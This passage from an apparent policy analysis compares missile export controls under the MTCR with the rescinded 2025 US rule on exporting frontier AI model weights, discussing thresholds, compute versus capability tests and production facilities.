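The MTCR and the weights rule differ most in how they treat allies. Under the MTCR, a Category I rocket faces a strong presumption of denial even when the buyer is a member, although in practice the exceptions have gone mainly to close allies. The weights rule listed the favored countries in the regulation itself. The list was shorter than many allied governments would have liked, and Gibson Dunn notes that it left out some members of NATO and the European Union, as well as Israel and Singapore. It included only 18 of the MTCR's 35 members, along with Taiwan, which is not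 a member. An American company could therefore have shared weights freely with an eligible firm in Taipei, while a firm in Lisbon or Prague would have faced a presumption of denial.

A missile exporter's government must accept responsibility for keeping a Category I item to its stated use. The weights rule required no comparable promise from the exporting or receiving government when a company used the license exception. It relied instead on technical conditions and yearly inspections by outside assessors. The inspections might have made it stronger than the missile rule in one respect, since GAO found that American officials had hardly ever visited the buyers of cruise missiles and drones. But the assessors would have checked whether the weights were secure, not whether the company was using them to design a weapon.

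Overall, the 2025 rule was less strict than Category I. It resembled a standing exemption for allies combined with an ordinary presumption of denial for everyone else. It also did not restrict hosted access, so a company that could not get the weights might still have been able to use the model over the internet.

### Objections to the rule

Many American technology companies warned the government before publication that the rule would disrupt their business, according to ArentFox Schiff. The docket of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed 67 comments by mid-May. Most of the rule dealt with chips, so objections to the rule as a whole did not always apply to the part about weights.

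In its public comment, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that American developers benefited from the worldwide spread of their models, because only global use could give them the data they needed for research. It pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose success had shown that the American lead was not secure. This is a good argument against making American models hard to use abroad, but a weaker one against the control on weights, since developers can collect usage data through hosted access, and the license exception would have let American companies keep their own weights in data centers across most of the world. The argument is stronger when a foreign customer insists on running the model itself, as a bank or a government ministry might, because that customer could have turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead.

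*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes the opposite complaint, calling the rule largely symbolic because of its exemptions. It notes that the exemption for published weights automatically covered models such as Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. A developer that could not get a license to sell its weights to one Brazilian company could apparently have published them for the whole world. But the rule mainly targeted expensive closed models, and few of their developers would want to do that. How much the rule could have achieved depended on how far closed models stayed ahead of published ones. If published models had caught up, the floor would have risen and the control would have applied to very little.

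The rule's complexity was a more practical problem. Perkins Coie thought it contained arguably the most complex export controls and license exceptions the bureau had ever issued. An exporter of weights had to know how much compute went into the model, how capable the best published model was, who ultimately owned the recipient and how secure the recipient's data center was. A missile exporter applying the Category I threshold, by comparison, needs to know the range and payload.

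### Rescission

The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that companies had 120 days from publication to comply, and a year to meet the storage conditions. The first deadline was 15 May 2025.

The Trump administration announced that month that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the bureau told its enforcement officials not to apply it and promised a formal notice and a replacement. The formal notice came eighteen months later, on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the rule and introduced new chip controls.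 The bureau confirmed in that regulation that it had never enforced the 2025 rule, so there are no approval figures for model weights to compare with the 69 percent for Huawei.

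## Whether model weights are a complete system

The case for treating frontier weights like long-range missiles has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Supplier states refuse to export complete missiles because a complete missile spares the buyer the hardest part of the work.
2. A frontier model's weights spare the recipient the cost and skill of training the model.
3. The harm that the weights make possible is comparably grave.
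4. If supplier states refuse to export the weights, the refusal will hold.
5. Supplier states should therefore apply a strong presumption of denial to frontier weights.

Whether premise 4 holds depends on copying, theft and foreign suppliers, and it could fail even if weights resembled missiles in every other way. No premise addresses what honest buyers would lose if they were refused, so someone could accept all four and still reject the conclusion. The strongest objection, that most uses of a model are civilian, concerns this loss.

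### Why suppliers refuse whole missiles

Richard Speier spent ten years at the US Defense Department helping to design, negotiate and run the MTCR. CSIS reprints part of his first-hand account of the negotiations, *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995). In June 1983, a Defense Department working group suggested banning exports of complete missiles, complete plants for making them and possibly their major subsystems. A country that wanted missiles would then have to assemble them from small pieces, which Speier calls "a difficult undertaking".

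Speier explains in a 2004 speech, *Complementary or Competitive?*, that some missiles contain hundreds of thousands of components, which all have to work the first time despite heat, vibration, pressure changes and long storage in the field. Suppliers therefore only have to block enough parts to slow a missile program down.

Suppose a missile has 1,000 parts that must all work, and each part works 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others. The missile then works only about 37 percent of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). Raising each part's reliability to 99.99 percent raises the missile's to about 90 percent. A country that buys a finished missile gets those small improvements without the years of testing it would need to find them itself.

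Premise 1 fairly describes the founders' reasoning but needs correcting, because the strict rule also covers major parts of missiles. Item 1 of the MTCR's Annex lists the complete systems: ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles, sounding rockets (smaller rockets used for research), cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones. Item 2 lists complete subsystems that could be used in them, including single rocket stages, re-entry vehicles, large motors and engines, guidance sets, and the mechanisms that arm and detonate a warhead. A guidance set qualifies if it is accurate enough for half of the payloads to land within 10 km of a target 300 km away.

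Governments may treat some Item 2 subsystems as Category II if the buyer has a listed harmless use for them, such as a guidance set for a manned aircraft. The exporter then needs end-use statements and must limit the quantity to what suits that use. Rocket stages have no such exception, and the only Item 2 engines that have one are certain small-thrust engines for satellites.

Supporters of a strict rule for weights can make a more modest claim than premise 2 suggests. Even if weights are not a complete system because they need computers to run on, they may still be like a rocket engine or a guidance set. A country that buys a large rocket engine does not yet have a missile, but it has skipped one of the hardest steps. The MTCR applies the same strong presumption of denial to engines and guidance sets as to complete missiles.

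A complete system can also be shipped in pieces. According to the MTCR handbook, manufacturers seldom ship a large rocket fully assembled. They send the stages in crates to a site near the launch pad for assembly. The open-weight Chinese model Kimi K3 comes as 96 files, according to the cloud company Hyperstack. A rule for weights would have to treat such a set as one item, or an exporter could send the files in 96 shipments and argue that no shipment contained a whole model.

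### A product with a model inside

Under the MTCR, a larger system that contains a Category I item is also treated as Category I, unless the item "cannot be separated, removed or duplicated".

Suppose an American company sells hospitals a diagnostic machine that stores a frontier model on ordinary internal drives. Anyone with administrator access could copy the weights, so under a rule with this clause the machine would face the same presumption of denial as the weights alone, despite its medical purpose.

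A household robot is a harder case if its maker encrypts the weights and decrypts them only inside a tamper-resistant chip. The exporter would have to persuade officials that no buyer could get the weights out. That would be hard to prove, especially when the buyer might be a government laboratory that could keep the robot for years. The answer could also change after the sale. If a researcher later found a flaw in the chip, someone could remove the weights from any robot the company had already exported.

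By contrast, an app that sends its users' questions to a hosted model contains no weights, so the clause would not apply to it.

The relative importance of the clause's three verbs differs between missiles and models, and for models "duplicated" matters by far the most. Taking an engine out of a larger machine leaves a gap that an inspector can see, but a buyer can copy a model's weights without changing the product, so an inspection after delivery might find nothing wrong. "Duplicated" probably would not cover distillation, in which a buyer trains a second model on the first one's outputs, because the result is a different set of weights with only some of the original's abilities.

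### What it takes to run a model

Premise 2 is easiest to test with numbers. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills

10^12 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes.

To run at a useful speed, the weights have to fit in the memory of AI accelerators, the specialized chips that do the calculations. Nvidia's B300, a current accelerator, has 288 gigabytes, so

1,000 / 288 ≈ 3.5

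and four chips can hold the model. They would have about 150 gigabytes left for working memory, where the model keeps track of the text that it is processing. Sellers usually offer these chips in servers of eight, which leaves much more room. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of a price index for AI hardware gives a median asking price of $544,280 for such a server, or $68,035 per chip.

A user can also rent the chips. In October 2026, Thunder Compute, which sells cloud computing, found prices from $7.10 to $17.80 an hour for one B300, so eight would cost about $57 to $142 an hour.

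Developers can reduce the memory a model needs by storing each parameter in fewer bits. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide to running a trillion-parameter model, calls for eight of Nvidia's older H200 chips at four bits per parameter. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but most are stored in about four bits each, so its files total about 1.56 terabytes. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model barely fits on one eight-chip B300 server. Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s, which are older still, for $64 an hour, and it was ready to answer questions eleven minutes after the software started.

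Training a model costs far more than buying the B300 server. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2025 American rule, would take 20,000 chips about 145 days, or roughly 70 million chip-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour that Hyperstack's price works out to, the run would cost about $139 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments, and the server costs about 0.4 percent of that.

The recipient also needs serving software, which loads the weights onto the chips and handles requests. vLLM, a free program that does this, supported Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot AI published the weights. A user with the right server can start the model with little more than one command. But to support the model, vLLM's engineers had to redesign how the program stores intermediate results and write new low-level code for the model's unusual architecture.

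Someone who stole the weights of a closed model would have no such help unless they also stole the developer's code. A licensed buyer could get a working system from the exporter if the rule for weights copied a provision in the MTCR's Annex. Under that provision, approval to export an item also covers the minimum technology and software the buyer needs to install, operate and maintain it, apart from source code.

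Running a large model well takes some skill, even with free software. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide for users of a computing cluster, covers dividing the model among chips, managing memory, tuning the scheduler and measuring performance. A competent engineer can do this work, and many organizations that could not train a frontier model employ such engineers.

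To do more than answer questions, the model needs tools, such as a web browser or a system for running code. It also needs users who know what to ask for. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that early adopters of two models with strong hacking skills still had to direct the models and check their work. Models are likely to need less of this help as they get better at working alone.

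The number of chips also limits how much work a model can do at once. In vLLM's tests, 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips produced up to 370 tokens a second for a single user of Kimi K3. That is much faster than anyone can type, but a state would need far more hardware to run thousands of copies. Chip controls can therefore limit the scale of misuse by someone who already has the weights, even if the controls can't prevent misuse entirely.

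### What a missile still needs

A buyer of a complete missile also needs other things before it can do any damage.

| What the recipient still needs | Complete missile | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A launcher | A server with about eight advanced chips |
| Means of causing harm | A warhead | For a cyberattack, little beyond an internet connection; for a biological weapon, a laboratory and materials |
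| Direction | A target and a flight path | Instructions and software tools |
| People | A trained launch crew | Engineers to run the model and users who can judge its work |

The MTCR counts a rocket as complete even if it has none of the items in the middle column. The vehicles that carry and launch missiles are listed only in Category II. The warhead has no entry of its own, although the mechanisms that detonate it do. For a state that wants nuclear weapons, the warhead is much harder to get than a launcher, and probably harder than the missile.

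So a critic cannot refute premise 2 just by showing that weights are useless without computers. In one respect weights are more complete than a missile, since recipients can buy or rent most of what they need to run the weights on the open market. The main exception is recipients in a country such as China, where American controls restrict sales of the best chips.

How complete the weights are also depends on the intended harm. A criminal group that wants to break into company networks needs the model, a server, some tools and a few skilled people. A group that wants to make a biological weapon needs all of that as well as a laboratory, materials and practical experience. The weights are close to a complete system for the first group but more like a guidance set for the second, because they solve one hard problem and leave others. Premise 2 is true in both cases, since neither group has to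 train the model, but it supports a strict rule better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

### How grave the harm is

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its refusals, so premise 3 depends on what the model can do without its developer's safeguards. The best public evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities so dangerous that it limited access to selected organizations, which were to use it to secure their software. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review by the research group Epoch AI, treats finding weaknesses in software and writing exploits to take advantage of them as separate skills, both of which an attacker needs.

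Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests on exploits into one score and compared models over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. In one set of tests, models had to complete whole attack scenarios. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 16.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and none for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, reached 36.7 percent.

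The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. At 21 notable organizations, reports of serious weaknesses were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The model's findings on curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, consisted of one minor weakness and four false alarms.

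The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. In one simulation, according to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed the full attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that cybersecurity specialists had reacted to the model in a more measured way than governments had. The model's quiet first month is weak evidence about the effects of exporting weights, because Anthropic had kept the weights and chosen who could use the model. Epoch AI concluded that if such hacking abilities became widely available, software makers would probably have to fix flaws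 much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

That would be serious, but it is not obviously comparable to a nuclear missile. When the Defense Department's working group chose its accuracy figure in 1983, it had in mind a 20-kiloton nuclear weapon, roughly the size of the Nagasaki bomb, aimed at a city. No evidence about Mythos Preview points to deaths on that scale. Cyberattacks can shut down hospitals and power grids, but victims can often restore their systems, and software makers can fix the exploited flaw for everyone else.

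Defenders can use the same abilities, whereas a Scud missile offers its potential victims no comparable benefit. In penetration testing, friendly experts try to break into a system. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models did the equivalent of a year of this testing in under three weeks.

Supporters of premise 3 can reasonably reply that officials should judge a model by its worst plausible use, as the MTCR's members judge missiles. A Scud with a conventional warhead does about as much damage as a large bomb, but the members presume against exporting it because of the worst thing it could carry. For a general-purpose model, the worst plausible use might be help with a biological weapon, which the Bureau of Industry and Security also warned about in 2025. But the tests of Mythos Preview's hacking skills can't show how close any model is to giving that help, and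 a recipient would still need the laboratory. A government that wanted to base a strict rule on this danger would need separate evidence for it.

The speed of improvement makes premise 3 more plausible for future models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Capabilities would grow almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one.

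The MTCR took more than four years to negotiate. Even at the slower rate, four years would bring six doublings, or a 64-fold increase. The trend may not last that long, but diplomats who started work on a rule for weights today would be writing it for models much more capable than any they could test. Premise 3 is the weakest of the first three for the models of mid-2026. The evidence supports some control on their weights, but it doesn't yet show a danger like the one that led the MTCR's founders to refuse almost every sale.

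### Civilian models and space rockets

Even if a frontier model could cause grave harm, nearly all of its users want help with ordinary work that has no equivalent for missiles, such as writing software, translating documents and looking for patterns in medical data. Strict controls could restrict this work too. Brockmann, writing for SIPRI, warns that controls on all widely applicable models would seriously disrupt research and trade.

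The usual reply is that space rockets are civilian too, and they are still in Category I. Speier, in *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?*, recounts that the seven founding governments argued about this for a year and a half. Some worried that restricting peaceful rockets would undermine support for restricting missiles. Speier writes that all seven eventually "yielded to the laws of physics". Space rockets and missiles use interchangeable hardware, technology and factories, so a government cannot control one without controlling the other. In his 2004 speech, Speier added that the seven had found identical controls very hard to accept but needed a clear line to coordinate their decisions.

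Later evidence supports the technical point. The MTCR handbook says the critical differences between ballistic missiles and space launchers are payload and intended use, and notes that several operational ballistic missiles have also launched satellites. SIPRI (2024) found that space launchers of all sizes use many of the same or similar technologies and major components as missiles. SIPRI (2022) said the small commercial launchers being developed may resemble ballistic missiles even more closely than older launchers.

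Model weights are at least as interchangeable between civilian and military use as rockets are. To turn a space launcher into a weapon, engineers have to fit a warhead and change the guidance. The model file that helps a bank test its own defenses can also help a criminal break in, with at most some extra training to remove its refusals. If the physical similarity between space launchers and missiles justified identical controls on both, the case against separate rules for civilian and military copies of the same weights is even stronger.

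CSIS draws a different lesson from the missile regime, arguing that officials have to look at actors and intentions rather than physics to tell good rockets from bad ones, and that the United States should lean toward approving sales to its close allies. The 2025 weights rule was closer to this view because it treated the same weights differently depending on where the recipient was headquartered. The United States has also relaxed its own policy on space launch vehicles, which makes the precedent somewhat weaker than it was in 1987.

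The comparison with space rockets shows that a civilian purpose need not exempt an item, but it doesn't show that refusal would be as small a burden for models as it was for rockets. Only a few governments and companies want to own a space launcher. Speier defended the strict rule by arguing that a country can enjoy the benefits of space rockets without possessing any, because it can buy launches in a competitive market. He suggested a similar arrangement for missile defense, in which the United States could protect its allies with interceptors that it continued to operate itself.

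Hosted access does the same for AI. As long as it remains available, a strong presumption of denial for weights would take away much less of a model's civilian value than a ban on using the model would.

Hosted access is not enough for everyone. A hospital may be unable to send patient records abroad, and a ministry may fear that a foreign provider will cut it off. States that wanted their own space rockets could make a similar argument about independence, but the MTCR's founders did not exempt those rockets on that ground. Hospitals and ministries greatly outnumber space agencies, so a government that applied the same rule to weights would have to refuse far more honest buyers.

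## The range and payload threshold, and what could replace it for AI

The Defense Department working group of June 1983 had to decide which missiles were "nuclear-capable". According to Speier's account, reprinted by CSIS, the group chose three figures: a payload of 500 kg, a range of 300 km, and an accuracy of 10 km at full range.

A staff member at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group set the payload figure near the bottom of that span. It based the range figure on Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. A planner there would need a range of about 300 km to keep missiles well behind the demilitarized zone and still hit targets well beyond it. The accuracy figure was roughly the smallest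 miss that would substantially reduce the damage to a spread-out city. The MTCR's Annex applies that figure to guidance sets but not to complete missiles.

Other accounts differ a little. Wolfsthal (1994) writes in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* that the founders modelled the figures on the Soviet Scud-B, which flies 300 km. Ozga (1994) reports in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* that a Canadian government release gave the warhead and the distances as reasons, but added that 300 km was a convenient and achievable figure for an international agreement. These explanations are compatible, since seven governments had to accept the Pentagon's numbers and a threshold that covered the Scud would have suited them. Only Speier's account is first-hand, and there is no reason to doubt its arithmetic because of the dislike of the State Department that Van Diepen warns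 of in the foreword.

The Livermore estimate was cautious. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes a 1966 Chinese warhead design that weighed about 1,300 kg and was reportedly passed to Pakistan in the early 1980s. Analysts later believed Pakistan had a warhead of around 500 kg.

### How officials measure a missile

Under the MTCR's definitions, range is the greatest distance a system can fly with full tanks on the best trajectory, in a standard atmosphere with no wind. For a drone, officials count the one-way distance, even if it is meant to return. They ignore external limits such as the range of a radio link. Payload is everything the vehicle carries that does not keep it flying, so it includes the warhead, decoys, arming mechanisms and removable supports.

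A missile flies farther with a lighter payload, so officials must also consider how much range the buyer could gain by reducing it. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) calls this "inherent capability". A missile meets the threshold if it can generate enough energy to carry 500 kg for 300 km, whatever its maker has demonstrated or advertised. Speier contrasts this with the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, which covered ballistic missiles according to their tested range. A country can stay within a limit on tested range by flying short tests.

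China and the United States had a long dispute over whether China's M-11 missile crossed the threshold. The M-11 reportedly carried 800 kg for 280 km, according to Wolfsthal, so China argued that it fell short. American officials replied that it would fly more than 300 km with a 500 kg payload.

A rough calculation supports the Americans. Over short distances, and ignoring air resistance, a ballistic missile's range grows with the square of its speed when the fuel runs out. Stretching 280 km to 300 km therefore takes only about 3.5 percent more speed. The speed comes from the rocket equation:

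speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch / mass when the fuel runs out)

CSIS's *DF-11*, a reference page on the missile under its Chinese military name, gives a launch weight of 3,800 kg. Suppose that this includes the 800 kg payload and that 2,400 kg of it is fuel, which is a guess. The logarithm is then

ln(3,800 / 1,400) ≈ 1.00 with 800 kg, and

ln(3,500 / 1,100) ≈ 1.16 with 500 kg.

The missile is about 16 percent faster and flies about 34 percent farther, for a total range of roughly 375 km. The guess about fuel matters little, since the range would still be about 357 km if fuel made up only half of the launch weight.

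China accepted the American definition in October 1994, after more than three years of sanctions and promises. Wolfsthal notes that even then, no Chinese official conceded that the definition covered the M-11.

### Complete systems below the line

Item 19 of the Annex lists complete rockets and drones that can fly 300 km but cannot carry 500 kg that far. They are in Category II, so they don't face the Category I presumption of denial. As examples, the MTCR handbook shows a Japanese research rocket that carries 250 kg for 400 km and a small drone that carries a one-kilogram camera load just as far.

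The members added Item 19 in 1992 and 1993. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, explains that inspectors in Iraq had found designs for chemical and biological warheads after the Gulf War. A nuclear weapon needs a minimum amount of fissile material, but a chemical or biological warhead can be much lighter than 500 kg. The members responded by adding a second tier of control and a test of the buyer's intent, and they kept the original threshold. Many other complete missiles, such as short-range antitank weapons, are not on the list.

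So completeness has never been enough to trigger the strong presumption of denial. Showing that AI weights are a complete capability, or nearly one, therefore isn't enough to justify that presumption for them. A small model that runs on a laptop is as complete as a frontier model, and a government would have no good reason to presume against exporting it. Classing weights as a subsystem would still require a threshold. Solid rocket motors with a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds are in Category I, while slightly smaller ones are in Category II.

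### What made the line usable

The missile threshold had advantages that a threshold for AI models might lack. It was based on one feared use, a crude nuclear warhead in a regional war, so officials could explain why they refused a 500 kg payload but not a 50 kg one. They could also estimate a missile's performance from its design. Even outsiders can do this. The Nautilus Institute's *Ballistics Missile Defense and the Missile Technology Control Regime* describes a calculation of how far an American naval interceptor would fly with 500 kg in place of its light kill vehicle. The calculation produced an answer even though some unpublished figures had to be guessed.

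The threshold has also been slow to become outdated. The 2024 Annex uses the same figures the founders announced in 1987, and a missile that could carry 500 kg for 300 km then can do no more now unless someone rebuilds it. Finally, the founders agreed on the numbers in advance, so governments did not have to negotiate the standard while reviewing a sale.

### Training compute

Training compute, the measure in the 2025 American rule, is the easiest measure to estimate from a model's design, because developers know it before training starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that favors compute thresholds, stresses that they are objective and let governments act early. Training compute is harder for outsiders to estimate, since a developer may not publish the number of parameters or the amount of training data, but officials could require an exporter to disclose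 both.

Compute is much less closely connected to a feared use than range and payload are. The Pentagon group derived 500 kg from the weight of a warhead, but nobody derived 10^26 operations from what it takes to build a biological weapon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker, who considers the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

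A compute threshold also goes out of date quickly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) reports that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Developers also improve models after the main training run by giving them tools or better ways of choosing among answers. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Anthropic informally estimated these gains at a further threefold a year, which would make the combined rate ninefold a year.

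Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 training operations today. The table shows how many it would take later if each rate continued.

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last figure is an extreme case, and that rate may well not last for three years. If it did, a single chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second could do the training in about two weeks. Even at the slowest rate, a threshold that was right when governments agreed on it would be nearly thirty times too high three years later.

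Governments could keep lowering the compute threshold. The European Commission can already update the one in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of the European Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, but a group like the MTCR would need all its members to agree to each change. A lower threshold would also come too late to control weights that companies had already exported. The floor in the 2025 rule could only have raised the threshold, even as cheaper training gave officials a reason to lower it.

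Training compute also doesn't measure what the buyer does with the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) looks at inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. An ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. None of the threshold rules the paper reviews attaches obligations to inference.

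This resembles the trade-off between range and payload, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that would take account of it:

score = *a* × log(training operations) + *b* × log(inference operations)

If *a* and *b* are both 1 and the logarithms are to base 10, a model trained with 10^26 operations that uses 10^15 operations on a task scores 26 + 15 = 41. A model trained with 10^24 operations gets the same score if it uses 10^17 on the task.

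The paper calls the measure imperfect, and the comparison with missiles shows two likely problems. One equation covers every rocket, but the right values of *a* and *b* would probably vary from task to task. And a missile can burn only the fuel that fits in it, while a buyer who has the weights can keep adding chips. The Annex handles the trade-off between range and payload by fixing the payload at 500 kg and setting the threshold by how far the missile can carry it. Officials could similarly fix an inference budget, such as $10,000 of computing per task, and test what the model can do with it, but they would then be measuring capability directly.

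### Measured capability

A capability threshold for AI could be based on a feared use, as the missile threshold was. Governments might apply a presumption of denial to exports of any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Cheaper training would not make this threshold obsolete, because a model that met it would be just as dangerous however little it cost to train.

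Nobody can run such a test until the model exists, which is a serious drawback for a rule about training. It matters less for an export rule, since officials need the answer only before the weights leave the country. But tests find only the dangers that someone thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives this as one reason to prefer compute. Even the Pentagon group, which knew it was worried about nuclear warheads, had to add a second tier for chemical and biological ones.

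The result also depends heavily on how officials run the test. In one of AISI's simulated attacks, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97). A rule could reasonably use either percentage, and the same model could exceed a threshold on one but not the other. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With three successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

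The missile regime had a similar problem with range, and its members solved it by specifying the fuel load, the trajectory and the weather. A standard for models would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools, the inference budget and whether the testers first train away the model's refusals.

An exporter who wants a license has a reason to test its model less thoroughly, much as China had a reason to quote the M-11's range with a heavy payload. Officials should therefore judge inherent capability here too, meaning what a skilled buyer could get out of the weights rather than what the developer's own test found. They have no equivalent of the rocket equation for calculating that upper limit. They can only keep testing, and a failure to elicit a capability may just mean that they did not try hard enough. Developers do not always explain how they allow for this uncertainty. *Evaluating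 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave one developer 25 percent for its description of how its capability assessments account for improvements made after training.

Such improvements can also come after the sale. A buyer might receive a model that is well below the threshold and, a year later, download free software that lets the model work on its own for much longer, without any change to the weights that officials approved.

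### A rough line that stayed put

A defender of AI thresholds could fairly point out that the missile threshold was never precise. It was based on one laboratory's estimate and one look at Korea, and real warheads turned out to weigh between about 500 and 1,300 kg.

The threshold fitted drones especially badly because a drone that stays in the air for a day or more carries a lot of fuel, and its owner can replace some of that fuel with a warhead. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Long Bow* describes a South Korean drone that the rule might have kept on the ground because someone could replace part of its 2,000 kg of fuel with a 500 kg warhead and still fly it more than 300 km. According to CSIS, the strong presumption of denial also covered some blimps and high-altitude balloons until the United States exempted slow aircraft from it in 2020.

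Exporters also design missiles to stay just under the threshold. The export version of one Chinese anti-ship missile flies 280 km, while China's own versions reach 460 to 500 km, according to *Pakistani Munitions*, a page on the defense news site Quwa. The threshold still helped in that case, because the buyer got a much shorter-range missile. A compute threshold would limit an AI developer less each year, because better methods would make each new model built just under it more capable than the last.

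An AI threshold has to stay roughly right for long enough to be useful, though it need not be exact. The missile threshold may have been wrong by a factor of two or three, but the error stayed much the same for decades, and governments learned to work around it. A compute threshold could be wrong by that much within a year. It would work better as a screen that officials use to choose which models to test, and it should expire on a set date unless governments renew it. *Beyond Training* notes that even some supporters of compute thresholds want capability tests alongside them.

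The test would then determine whether the strong presumption of denial applied, so governments would have to agree on the test's conditions before anyone applied for a license. The United States and China argued for more than three years about whether the M-11 missile met the range and payload threshold, even though physics can be used to calculate both. If two governments took that long to settle a dispute over a model's score, its developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

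## Production facilities and technology

The missile regime's strictest rule applies to factories. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, members will not authorize the transfer of Category I production facilities "until further notice", and the ban is still in force. Members can sometimes approve the transfer of a missile if they receive binding undertakings, but this exception does not extend to production facilities. Spector traces the ban to the original guidelines of 1987, and the same sentence appears in a January 1993 text posted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

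The Guidelines give no reason for the ban, but it is probably that a plant turns its buyer into a supplier. After selling a country 20 missiles, the seller can refuse to sell it any more. If the country instead buys a plant that makes 20 a year, it could have 200 after ten years. It could also sell some of them to states that no MTCR member would supply, so one exception for a plant could undo many refusals.

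When the United States loosened its missile export policy in January 2025, it kept a ban on exporting production facilities, but apparently a narrower one. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*, the policy rules out complete facilities with everything a country needs to produce a Category I system independently. The MTCR's Annex defines a production facility more broadly, as an installation for development or for "one or more phases" of production. A final assembly hall would seem to meet the Annex's definition without being complete in the American sense. The difference could soon matter if allies make more American systems under license, which would be hard to arrange without sending them some of the production facilities. Wilson and Swope (2025), in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, welcomed the new policy partly because it should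 allow more of this licensed production.

### Machines, software and know-how in the Annex

The Annex defines production equipment as tooling such as jigs, moulds, dies and test machines. It defines a production facility as that equipment and its specially designed software, integrated into an installation. Item 2 also lists separate pieces of production equipment for subsystems, such as a mould for one type of rocket stage. The mould is in Category I but is not a facility, so a government could still approve its export on rare occasions.

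Most factory machines fall outside both entries because they can make other types of component and so are not "specially designed". The Annex lists general-purpose machines in Category II instead and describes them by performance. Examples are certain computer-controlled flow-forming machines, which shape metal into motor cases, and vacuum mixers for propellant that hold at least 110 liters.

The software entries in Items 1 and 2 cover programs for running production facilities and for operating engines, guidance sets and other subsystems. They also cover software that improves a guidance set until it reaches Category I accuracy. Without that provision, an exporter could ship a less accurate guidance set and send the upgrade later. A rule for AI models would need a similar provision, since a developer could export a model just below the threshold and then send an update that raises it above.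 The Annex lets exporters fix bugs in items they have legally exported, as long as the fix does not otherwise enhance performance.

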